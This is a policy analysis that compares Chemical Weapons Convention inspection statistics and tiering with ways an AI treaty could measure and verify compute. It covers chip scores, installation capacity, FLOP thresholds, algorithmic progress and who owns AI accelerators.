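The OPCW can also check paperwork from The Hague by comparing what exporting and importing countries report. For 2023, members reported 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold. The two sides' figures did not match in 567 of them, or 70%, about the same share as the year before. Most of these mismatches probably come from different ways of counting, since they involve 89 countries and a conspiracy that large is unlikely. But with mismatches this common, a real diversion could easily go unnoticed. The volumes are also large. Members traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals, some 60 times as much as Schedule 2.

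In 2023 and 2024, no member asked for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. In practice, checks on civilian industry depend on declarations and routine visits.

### A national example

Britain publishes yearly figures that go back to 1997. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) reports that in 2025, 66 organisations declared making unlisted organic chemicals, nine submitted declarations for Schedule 2 chemicals and one did so for Schedule 1. No organisation declared producing a Schedule 3 chemical, down from 14 in 1998. These figures count organisations, each of which may run several sites.

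Another 253 organisations, the largest group, fall outside the inspected tiers. They handled Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemicals in amounts too small for an individual declaration. The government collects their figures and sends the OPCW only a national total. Britain sets no minimum quantity for this reporting, so even very small users must report to the government.

In 2025, eleven organisations held British licences to produce, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals for pharmaceutical, medical or research purposes. Only one of them declared a Schedule 1 facility to the OPCW, the defence laboratory at Porton Down.

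International inspectors made five visits to Britain in 2025, three to makers of unlisted organic chemicals and two to Porton Down, one of them to its facility for old chemical weapons. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) records ten visits in 2024, including three to Schedule 2 sites and six to makers of unlisted organic chemicals. A single year's odds in a country this size are mostly noise. Over the ten years to 2025, inspectors made 40 visits to British makers of unlisted chemicals, and there were on average 77 declaring organisations. That is about a 5% chance per organisation per year, compared with 3% per site worldwide.

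The national cap may explain part of the difference. If each organisation had one site, the formula would have allowed Britain seven light-tier visits in 2015, 2016 and 2019, and six in 2024, which is how many it received. Britain therefore seems to have been at or near its ceiling in those years, whereas a country with a thousand sites would reach its ceiling after visits to 2% of them.

### Does the checking follow the risk?

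About two-thirds of inspections go to other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), which make no scheduled chemicals, and about one in 18 goes to sites that handle actual warfare agents. Each OCPF still gets very little attention, because OCPFs make up 88% of inspectable sites.

Inspectors' working time is a better measure than the number of visits. In 2024 the OPCW spent about 21 inspector-days on each Schedule 1 visit, 18 on each Schedule 2 visit, ten on each Schedule 3 visit and eight on each OCPF visit. Averaged over all inspectable sites, a Schedule 1 facility gets 8.2 inspector-days a year and a Schedule 2 site gets 3.3. Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs each get about 0.26, or roughly two hours.

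Checking falls steeply from one schedule to the next at the top of the scale, but a plant making phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, is no more likely to be inspected than one making an unlisted solvent. The Schedule 3 listing does bring some extra reporting and a paperwork rule for exports to the few countries outside the treaty.

One defence of this result is that the danger depends on the plant as well as the chemical. According to UK government guidance on inspections (2016), makers of unlisted chemicals matter because of their versatile production capabilities. A phosgene plant usually makes one product in dedicated equipment, and its owner could not easily switch to nerve agents. A plant that makes small batches of pesticide or drug ingredients might be able to switch if it has corrosion-resistant reactors and staff who know phosphorus chemistry. A government hiding a weapons programme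 in civilian industry would have good reason to choose the second kind of plant.

That argument justifies frequent visits to the versatile plants, but the OCPF category is far broader and includes large sites that make a single bulk product, such as urea or methanol, and would be awkward places to produce a weapon. The weighting in the random draw is supposed to favour the more relevant plants. Members were still discussing how well it did so in their 2023 and 2024 consultations on industry inspections.

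The chemical regime has had trouble finding the few sites that matter within a category defined by general capability, and the same difficulty would arise with computing hardware. A rule based on chip type resembles the schedules, while a rule based on what a site could do with its chips resembles the reasoning behind OCPFs. The chemical regime uses both kinds of rule.

### Verification across treaties

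Wilfred Wan and four co-authors asked the wider question of whether states build stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, used 31 agreements from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament in Uppsala. They gave each agreement a score from 0 to 100, built from six features of its verification system:

- the number of checking mechanisms
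- how deep inspectors' access goes
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically or can be delayed or refused
- whether the treaty provides for states' own remote monitoring, such as satellites
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

Mechanism count and access have the highest weights (2.0 each), followed by automatic triggers and phase coverage (1.5 each). Readers can change the weights in an online tool and see how the ranking changes.

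Treaties on high-risk weapons scored on average 14 points higher than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed system of inspections, scored 18.8. The Open Skies treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation flights over each other, scored 36.5, above the high-risk average. Nuclear agreements scored highest, led by START I at 58.7 and New START at 56.8.

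Wan and colleagues attribute the top scores to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and equal means to insist on strict checks, while agreements among many states produced weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. The fourth-highest score, 48.8 for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, does not fit this explanation well, because several powers negotiated limits that fell on one country.

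The work came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and the team chose the score's weights itself. The score rates what a treaty provides for, so it would not change if an inspectorate ran out of money and stopped visiting. Each agreement gets a single number, which hides differences within the agreement, and the team reports no score for the CWC.

The same governments negotiated all of the CWC's tiers at the same time, so comparing the tiers holds the politics constant, which the score cannot do. Attention per site still rises about thirtyfold from the lightest tiers to the strictest. Wan and colleagues expect that it would be more feasible for an AI agreement to scale the number of compliance mechanisms with risk than to scale the intrusiveness of inspections, and they suggest reporting duties and checks that start at a trigger. The chemical negotiators did vary intrusiveness,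 with four-day visits in one tier and one-day visits in another. But foreign inspectors could walk through a chemical factory without seeing much beyond pipes and records, and the owners of AI models may have more to lose from a visit.

### The 2026 budget shortfall

The odds in the table depend on governments paying their dues on time. Late payments forced the OPCW to take €3 million from its working capital in 2025. In March 2026, then Director-General Fernando Arias warned that rising travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW from completing that year's 210 industry visits.

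The organisation's financial position became much worse in November. Arias's successor, Sabrina Dallafior, told members on 23 November that it was in a "precarious situation" (Deutsch 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Reuters). A quarter of its €83 million annual budget was missing. She had written to staff that the largest payer had not paid its full contribution for 2026. She did not name the United States, but two other sources told Reuters that it was in arrears.

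Greg Koblentz, an American specialist in biological and chemical weapons, put the US contribution at €17 million, of which the US had paid 20% by October, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). If the US had paid nothing more since then, it accounted for about two-thirds of the budget gap. The OPCW had also used up an €8 million reserve.

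Dallafior asked every division of the permanent staff to pause operations from 1 December while it revised its plans for 2027, TASS (2026) reported. According to Reuters, the affected activities include deployments to Syria, where inspectors and the new government have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons. Because the request covered all divisions, it presumably included industry inspections. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) quotes a further warning that planned operations would have to stop from 1 January unless the arrears were paid very soon.

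Cuts are likely to fall hardest on the light tiers. The OPCW missed its target by four visits in 2023, cancelling two at Schedule 3 sites and two at OCPFs, according to its report for that year. If arrears held the total to 80 visits, as the pandemic did in 2021, and Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites kept the 60 they received in 2025, 20 would remain for the 4,815 Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. The average wait for an inspector would rise from about 34 years to about 240.

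## How could one measure how close computing hardware is to a forbidden use?

The chemical schedules depend on a fixed property, toxicity. Sarin is as poisonous in a university laboratory as in an artillery shell, and its toxicity has not changed since negotiators listed it. The danger of an AI accelerator depends on how many are connected and what they are used for. One H100 running at a third of its rated speed would take about 960 years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand of them, wired together, would take five weeks, and might be used the following month to answer customers' questions.

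A treaty drafter could measure the chip, the installation that joins chips together, or the activity the installation carries out. Governments and researchers have tried all three.

### The chip

The most developed measures of a chip come from US export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes. BIS scores chips by total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

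TPP = 2 × MAC TOPS × bit length

A MAC, or multiply-accumulate, is one multiplication followed by one addition, the step that makes up most AI arithmetic. The 2 is there because each MAC counts as two operations. MAC TOPS is how many trillion MACs the chip can perform per second. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number.

*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a proposal for metering computing capacity, lists the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, which is 494.5 trillion MACs:

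2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

Nvidia also advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for the same chip. That figure assumes that at least two numbers in every group of four are zeros, which the chip can skip. BIS uses only the speed the chip reaches without skipping zeros.

A chip usually runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the bit length keeps the score roughly constant. An H100 scores about 16,000 at 8 bits too. Where the scores differ, BIS uses the highest.

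Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,824 converts it to H100-equivalents, but the result can depend on the bit length. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, performs 4,500 trillion FLOP per second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits. Multiplying speed by bit length gives a TPP of 36,000 or 56,000, equivalent to 2.3 or 3.5 H100s. A treaty that allowed an operator 10,000 H100-equivalents would therefore permit about 4,400 B300s on the 8-bit count and 2,800 on the 4-bit count. Developers mostly train at 8 or 16 bits and often run finished models at 4, so the fairer conversion depends on how the chips will be used.

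If a limit used TPP alone, a manufacturer could evade it by dividing one large chip into several small ones. Four quarter-sized H100s would score about 3,960 each, below the 4,800 at which the strictest US controls begin, but together they could do as much arithmetic as one H100. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 mm², so its density is 19.4, and each quarter-sized chip would have the same density. Performance density is the chip measure most like toxicity, since toxicologists also compare poisons by their effect for a given amount. But many small, harmless processors also have high performance density, and US rules ignore density in chips with a TPP below 1,600.

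Neither measure accounts for memory, which often decides how well a chip runs a finished model. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), a chip running a simple model must read every parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes (GB). The chip reads its memory at 3,350 GB per second, so it can produce at most 48 tokens per second for a single user. The arithmetic for those tokens uses less than 1% of the chip's rated speed. Operators can produce more tokens per second by serving many users at once, because each reading of the parameters then serves all of them, but memory still often limits speed.

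Chips' arithmetic speed is growing faster than their memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released since the mid-2000s and found that speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 years to double. Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for export to China, has a TPP of only about 2,370, but Nvidia rates its memory bandwidth at about 4,000 GB per second, higher than the H100's. An inspector relying on TPP would count the H20 as 0.15 of an H100, even where it serves a chatbot's users about as well as an H100 does.

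BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) uses both numbers. The agency considers exports to China case by case if a chip scores under 21,000 and reads memory at under 6,500 GB per second. Applicants must also report the chip's memory capacity, peak power use and the speed of its links to other chips.

Those links determine how well chips work as a group. The H100's links carry 900 GB per second. The first US rule, in 2022, covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and had links of at least 600 GB per second. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says BIS dropped the link test in 2023, after Nvidia had designed chips around it. Slow links may not be much of an obstacle. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s, versions of the H100 with slower links, and used software to make up for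 the difference.

A drafter could combine all these properties into one score. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* compares chips with an H100 on speed, memory size, memory bandwidth, link speed and power use. Its starting weights come from industry experience and have not yet been calibrated. A treaty score would also need different weights for different dangers, since training depends heavily on links and inference on memory. The score would describe only the chip, so a treaty would have to count how many chips an owner has separately.

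### The installation

An installation's capacity is its number of chips multiplied by the H100-equivalents of each chip. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used a measure of this kind. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the order covered clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. At 16-bit precision, 10²⁰ operations per second is about 100,000 H100s.

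The order included the network because training needs one. Each chip works on a share of the data, and the chips then combine their adjustments to the model before the next step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per adjustment, each chip's adjustments take up 140 GB. The H100's own links could carry this in 0.16 seconds and a 100-gigabit connection in 11 seconds, but a one-gigabit office line would take 19 minutes. If every step had to wait that long, a large training run would take impractically long. Inference needs much less communication because small groups of chips can serve different users separately.

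Training can also work with less communication if the chips combine their results less often. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), groups of chips worked separately and exchanged results 500 times less often, with no loss in the model's quality. On the office line, that would cut the average delay to about two seconds per step. The largest model had only 400 million parameters, so the experiment does not show that a frontier developer could train over the internet, but it suggests that a network test will become less useful over time.

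Older export rules show how a score for a whole installation can become outdated. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) still restricts whole computers above 70 "weighted teraFLOPS" and equipment that joins computers through fast links. That measure counts only 64-bit arithmetic, which weapons designers need for accurate physical simulations. AI needs much less precision, and Nvidia has given 64-bit arithmetic less space on its chips since the H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best chip of 2025 was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64 bits, although the two companies' chips are much closer in the arithmetic that AI uses. Ranking AI clusters by the old score would therefore put many of them in the wrong order. BIS closed this gap in its 2022 and 2023 rules by also covering computers of any size that contain a controlled AI chip.

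Outsiders can roughly estimate computing capacity from electricity use, but the conversion changes with each generation of chips. For example, the 10 MW that Koopmanschap and Barten give for 10,000 H100-equivalents applies to actual H100s. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, whereas a B300 draws about 1,100 watts and does the work of 2.3 to 3.5 H100s. If the power used by cooling and other equipment falls in proportion, the same capacity in B300s would need only 4.4 to 6.9 MW, and satellites might miss the site.

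Capacity also limits what an operator can do in a given time. A site with 1,000 H100s running at a third of their rated speed can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If a treaty forbids runs of that size, inspectors who know the site's capacity know that it could not have broken the rule in six months. They cannot tell from capacity alone whether a site large enough to break the rule has done so.

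### The activity

Most harm would come from particular uses of computing, so a treaty could measure those directly. For pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers use a simple estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

For each token, training takes about two FLOP per parameter to compute the model's prediction and four more to compute how to adjust the parameters. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

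In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful ones more likely. Writing an attempt is inference and takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, while learning from it takes about six. If the model learns from every attempt, a quarter of the computation is inference, and the share is larger if the developer discards some attempts. A treaty that limits "training compute" would have to specify whether this inference counts. Small, loosely connected groups of chips can write the attempts, so a developer doing mostly reinforcement learning has less need of the fast network that distinguishes a training cluster.

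Developers have greatly increased this kind of training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute used previously. A compute limit on pre-training alone would have missed much of this training. Koopmanschap and Barten describe one treaty proposal that sets a separate, lower limit for training after pre-training, and another that would require a license for any modification that makes a model more capable, regardless of how many FLOP it uses.

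Large-scale inference can be dangerous without any new training. An operator can let a model work longer on each problem, which often improves the answer, or run many copies at once. Each of 10,000 H100s could hold a copy of the 70-billion-parameter model described above and produce up to 48 tokens per second. For a model that can help attackers break into computer systems, the number of copies running may matter as much as the FLOP used to train it. A limit on new training also would not apply to a model trained before the treaty existed.

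Total FLOP measures the forbidden use more directly than capacity does, but inspectors can determine it only from records or monitoring devices inside the operation. They also need separate methods to tell training from inference.

### Does FLOP track danger?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the best-known case for counting FLOP. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Developers can calculate training compute before training begins, whereas tests for dangerous abilities require a model to test. Outsiders can also check the amount of compute used, at least in principle. Because compute tracks cost, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter to select models for testing, not to decide what precautions each model needs.

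Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. A year later, the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed it. Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. By the estimate above, training took around 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10²³ for Llama 3 8B, about a fifth as much. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore have banned Falcon but allowed Llama 3 8B, the better model.

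The two papers disagree more about the consequences of a mistake than about the facts. A national regulator that uses FLOP as a filter can tolerate missing an occasional capable small model, since it can investigate the model later under other powers. A government that wanted to cheat on a treaty would look for exactly those models. Hooker's objection is therefore stronger against a treaty ceiling than against the filter that Heim and Koessler defend. Baker and colleagues make the related point that even if inspectors could prove that a model took fewer than a set number of operations, someone would still have to show that the limit dealt with the risk.

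Evidence since 2024 has strengthened Hooker's side. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that OpenAI had trained the more capable GPT-5 with less compute. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so ranking OpenAI's flagship models by training FLOP would have put the older, weaker one first. Epoch thought OpenAI had used less compute because reinforcement learning was giving a better return than more pre-training, and OpenAI had not had time to scale it up fully. Epoch expected OpenAI's next generation to use more compute again. OpenAI has published neither figure, so the comparison rests on Epoch's inferences.

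The GPT-5 case is stronger evidence against ranking models by FLOP than against using a round-number threshold. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would probably have covered both runs. A measure accurate only to within a factor of ten can still separate frontier models from a small company's work, though it can't rank two frontier models. A treaty would need that ranking only if its ceiling fell between them.

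### How thresholds drift

How quickly a FLOP limit would have to fall depends on how fast algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months cuts the compute needed by a factor of roughly three each year, and halving every five months cuts it by a factor of a little over five.

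Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because a dangerous capability requires that much when governments sign. The table gives the FLOP needed for the same capability later if the requirement falls threefold a year, or sixfold, which is slightly faster than that range allows. The training times assume 1,000 H100s running at a third of their rated speed.

| Years after signing | FLOP needed, falling 3× a year | Time on 1,000 H100s | FLOP needed, falling 6× a year | Time on 1,000 H100s |
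|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 9.6 years | 10²⁶ | 9.6 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 years | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 13 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 14 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 130 days | 4.6 × 10²³ | 16 days |

After three years, a developer could reach the forbidden capability with 1/27 of the permitted compute at the slower rate, or 1/216 at the faster one. A developer who used the full allowance could lawfully train a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁷ or 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at signing, respectively. Chips would also improve. At the doubling time that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, 1,000 new chips after three years would be about 4.3 times as fast as 1,000 new chips at signing, which would cut the 130 days to 30 and the 16 days to four. A treaty that limited the number of chips without adjusting for their speed would loosen even faster.

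These rates may exaggerate the danger from small operators. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) ran experiments on the main innovations of the same period and traced most of the gain to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run, and the paper concludes that small models have progressed much more slowly than researchers had assumed. The required compute might therefore fall more slowly as runs become smaller, and a cheat with a few hundred chips would gain less than the table implies. The table also leaves out reinforcement learning, where efficiency could improve at a different rate, and Ho and colleagues' data stop before it became a large part of training.

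A regulator who wants to cover only the leading models has to raise the threshold over time. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising that threshold to 10²⁶ so that it still singles out the largest models, because frontier runs have grown so quickly. A treaty against a particular capability would instead lower its threshold over time and cover more operators every year.

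### The nearest thing to toxicity

In the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxicity measures what a chemical could do in the wrong hands, whatever its present owner intends. The closest equivalent for computing is an installation's capacity, counted in H100-equivalents that one operator controls and can use together. Capacity determines how quickly the operator could complete a forbidden run, even if the chips are serving customers today. Inspectors need each chip's score to calculate capacity, but the score alone is not enough, because a single chip that would need 960 years to complete the run is no threat. What the chips are being used for corresponds to the Convention's general purpose criterion, which depends on what the holder intends to do with a chemical.

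Capacity is still a poorer guide than toxicity. It is more informative about training than about inference, and an operator can hide it by dividing the chips among buildings, whereas a tonne of sarin is just as lethal per gram after it is divided. Better algorithms also let the same capacity do more. Over the almost 20 months it took to list the Novichok agents, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall about sixfold at the slower rate in the table and about 20-fold at the faster one.

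## How commercial is AI compute, and does the chemical rule still sort it?

Capacity in H100-equivalents is a rough measure of danger. The chemical rule weighs danger against the size of the lawful trade, so a drafter copying it also needs a measure of trade. Most chip companies do not publish how many AI accelerators they sell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* has the fullest public estimates, based on company revenue, analysts' figures and press reports.

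### How many accelerators exist, and who owns them

By the end of 2025, customers had bought accelerators equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten give Epoch's total as 20.2 million chips, but this appears to be the same total in H100-equivalents, which can be quite different from the number of physical chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's in-house accelerators (TPUs), shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI equates those with 2 million H100s, a tenth of what the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

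The total covers accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which supply most of the world's AI compute. It leaves out gaming cards but includes retired chips and chips still waiting to be installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if it takes six months. Epoch AI thinks most of its sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

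Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. In October 2026, it found that the computing capacity manufacturers add each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a treaty defined "large commercial quantities" as a fixed number of H100-equivalents, the definition would soon be outdated.

Five companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data-centre fleets. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also notes, based on Nvidia's disclosures, that Nvidia's four or five largest customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue.

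Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That share excludes smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. One estimate puts smuggled Nvidia chips at more than 100,000 in 2024, which would raise China's total by roughly a tenth. Another 3.4 million H100-equivalents, about a sixth of the world total, belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners.

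### What the owners use them for

The companies that own the most chips are often not the ones that train the best-known models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading American developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned the chips. The last column gives each estimate as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running.

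| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
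| Total | 6.13 million | | 38% |

If only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, the five developers' share rises to about half.

Much of what these developers do is ordinary commerce. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users and the other half for research and development, which includes training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts the share of that spending that went to final training runs, the ones that produce a released model, at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Epoch estimates the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest of the research and development compute spending paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

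These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the world's AI compute produces new frontier models. If all five developers split their compute as OpenAI did, with half going to research and a tenth of that half to final runs, final runs would use about 2% of the compute running worldwide, or 300,000 H100-equivalents. With MiniMax's ratio, the share would be about 4%. But Epoch's ratios are based on spending, and final runs do more arithmetic per dollar than experiments because they keep the chips busier. The estimate also leaves out other developers that train models, and a treaty with a low ceiling would forbid many experiments as well as final runs.

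Some of the remaining compute runs recommender systems, which choose the posts, advertisements or products each person sees. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that Meta split its compute about equally between recommenders and frontier AI in mid-2025. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. If the split still held, its recommenders had over a million, roughly as much compute as Anthropic had in total. Meta was moving resources towards frontier AI by then, so the figure may be lower.

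Nobody has published a worldwide breakdown of compute by inference, research and final training runs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the hyperscalers' use into renting to customers, supplying their own AI laboratories and running their other products, but calls the relative size of the three "quite unclear". It also tracks owners, not locations, so it doesn't show how the total is split between very large buildings and small ones.

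The division will probably change too. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute about fourfold a year, while the world's stock has been tripling. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the total and would have about 80% within five years if they kept up that pace. Epoch doubts the industry could sustain such growth. But if it did, operators with no connection to frontier AI would account for much less of the lawful trade, although the two companies' own sales to the public would still be part of it.

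### Danger and trade rise together

Buyers of most chemicals gain nothing from toxicity. A poisonous solvent needs special tanks, trained handlers and insurance, so a factory will choose a safer one if it works as well. Most chemicals are therefore easy to place in a tier, because those closest to weapons tend to have small markets. Phosgene is an exception because the reactivity that makes it useful to plastics manufacturers also destroys lung tissue.

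Accelerators sell because of the same properties that make them dangerous. A company running a chatbot and a company training a model that a treaty forbids both want fast arithmetic, fast memory and fast links between chips, and both switch when a better chip appears. The B300 was Nvidia's best training chip in January 2026, when The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that it already brought in most of the company's AI revenue, while the H100's share had dropped below 10%.

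The chemical criteria, read literally, give strange results for these chips. No accelerator on the market meets the Schedule 1 test of "little or no use" for permitted purposes, so the strictest tier would be empty. Every successful accelerator sells in "large commercial quantities" and would go in Schedule 3. Schedule 2 would get only commercial failures and old models going out of production, so inspectors would watch a slow chip with few buyers more closely than the B300.

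Governments could avoid this outcome by deciding that danger outweighs trade and placing the B300 in the strictest tier, since the treaty's guidelines only require them to consider each criterion. But the size of the trade would then have no influence on the result, and most of the industry's current output would fall under rules that the chemical negotiators designed for sarin. The chemical rule can leave a few hard cases like phosgene to judgement because most chemicals are easier to place, but nearly every important accelerator is a hard case.

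### Five operators sorted three ways

The result changes if a treaty sorts something other than chips. Suppose it has a strict tier with continuous monitoring and a light tier with declarations and occasional checks, and that it ignores everything else. The table places five operators by three different rules:

- **Chip:** any chip with large lawful sales goes in the light tier.
- **Installation:** the light tier starts at 100 H100-equivalents under one operator and the strict tier at 10,000.
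- **Activity:** training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is strict, and any other work on at least 100 H100-equivalents is light.

The cut-offs and operator sizes are illustrative, except for the frontier site, which is about as large as Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis. The third column shows how long each operator would take to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at a third of rated speed.

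| Operator | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | By chip | By installation | By activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a fast gaming card | 0.33 | 2,900 years | light | none | none |
| Owner of an eight-chip server | 8 | 120 years | light | none | none |
| University cluster | 500 | 23 months | light | light | light |
| Inference site for a shopping platform | 20,000 | 17 days | light | strict | light |
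| Frontier training site | 300,000 | 28 hours | light | strict | strict |

Sorting by chip puts all five in one tier. A stricter cut-off based on chip speed would not help much. A gaming card a third as fast as an H100 has a TPP of about 5,300, which is above the strictest US cut-off of 4,800. At 8-bit precision, the B300 is only about seven times as fast as that card. The installations in the table differ in capacity by a factor of 900,000, which leaves far more room to draw a line between dangerous and harmless ones.

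Sorting by installation therefore separates the gamer and the small firm from everyone else, and the university from the two large sites, but it does not separate the shopping platform from the frontier developer. Either could complete the forbidden run within three weeks, if the shopping platform's chips have a network fast enough for training. A slower network would delay the platform somewhat, but the operator could upgrade it.

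The activity rule separates those last two, but inspectors can apply it only from inside the operation, and the activity can change within a day. It also needs a careful definition. According to Epoch AI, many recommender systems now use large transformers, the same kind of model as a chatbot. The shopping platform has to train its recommender, so a rule against "large training runs" could cover its ordinary business. A rule that covered only general-purpose models would need a way for inspectors to recognise one.

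The table also depends on the ceiling. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest ceiling among current proposals, the university cluster would reach the limit in about ten weeks, so the line for strict checks would have to move down to include it. The line could also be too high to cover sites in some countries. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer site and the world's largest. A threshold meant to single out the biggest American sites might miss it.

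### Reactors, fermenters and data centres

Commerce can also make checking difficult because inspectors learn things beyond what they came to check. An article in War on the Rocks on verifying limits to AI draws on a theory of this problem by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Nearly all military technology has some civilian use, and they ask why states can still limit some weapons but not others. They explain the difference by two properties of the technology.

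Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether military and civilian developers build it differently, where and how owners deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. If the two uses look alike, treaty parties need closer inspections to detect cheating.

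Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. It depends on how many tasks the technology performs and how cheaply people can adopt it. If a technology is widespread, an inspector checking one weapon may also learn about many other military systems or commercial products, so a government will be slower to let the inspector in.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 arms technologies since the sixteenth century, some of which changed category over time, and compared the results with the history of negotiations.

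| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships between the world wars: limits that each side checked with its own intelligence |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

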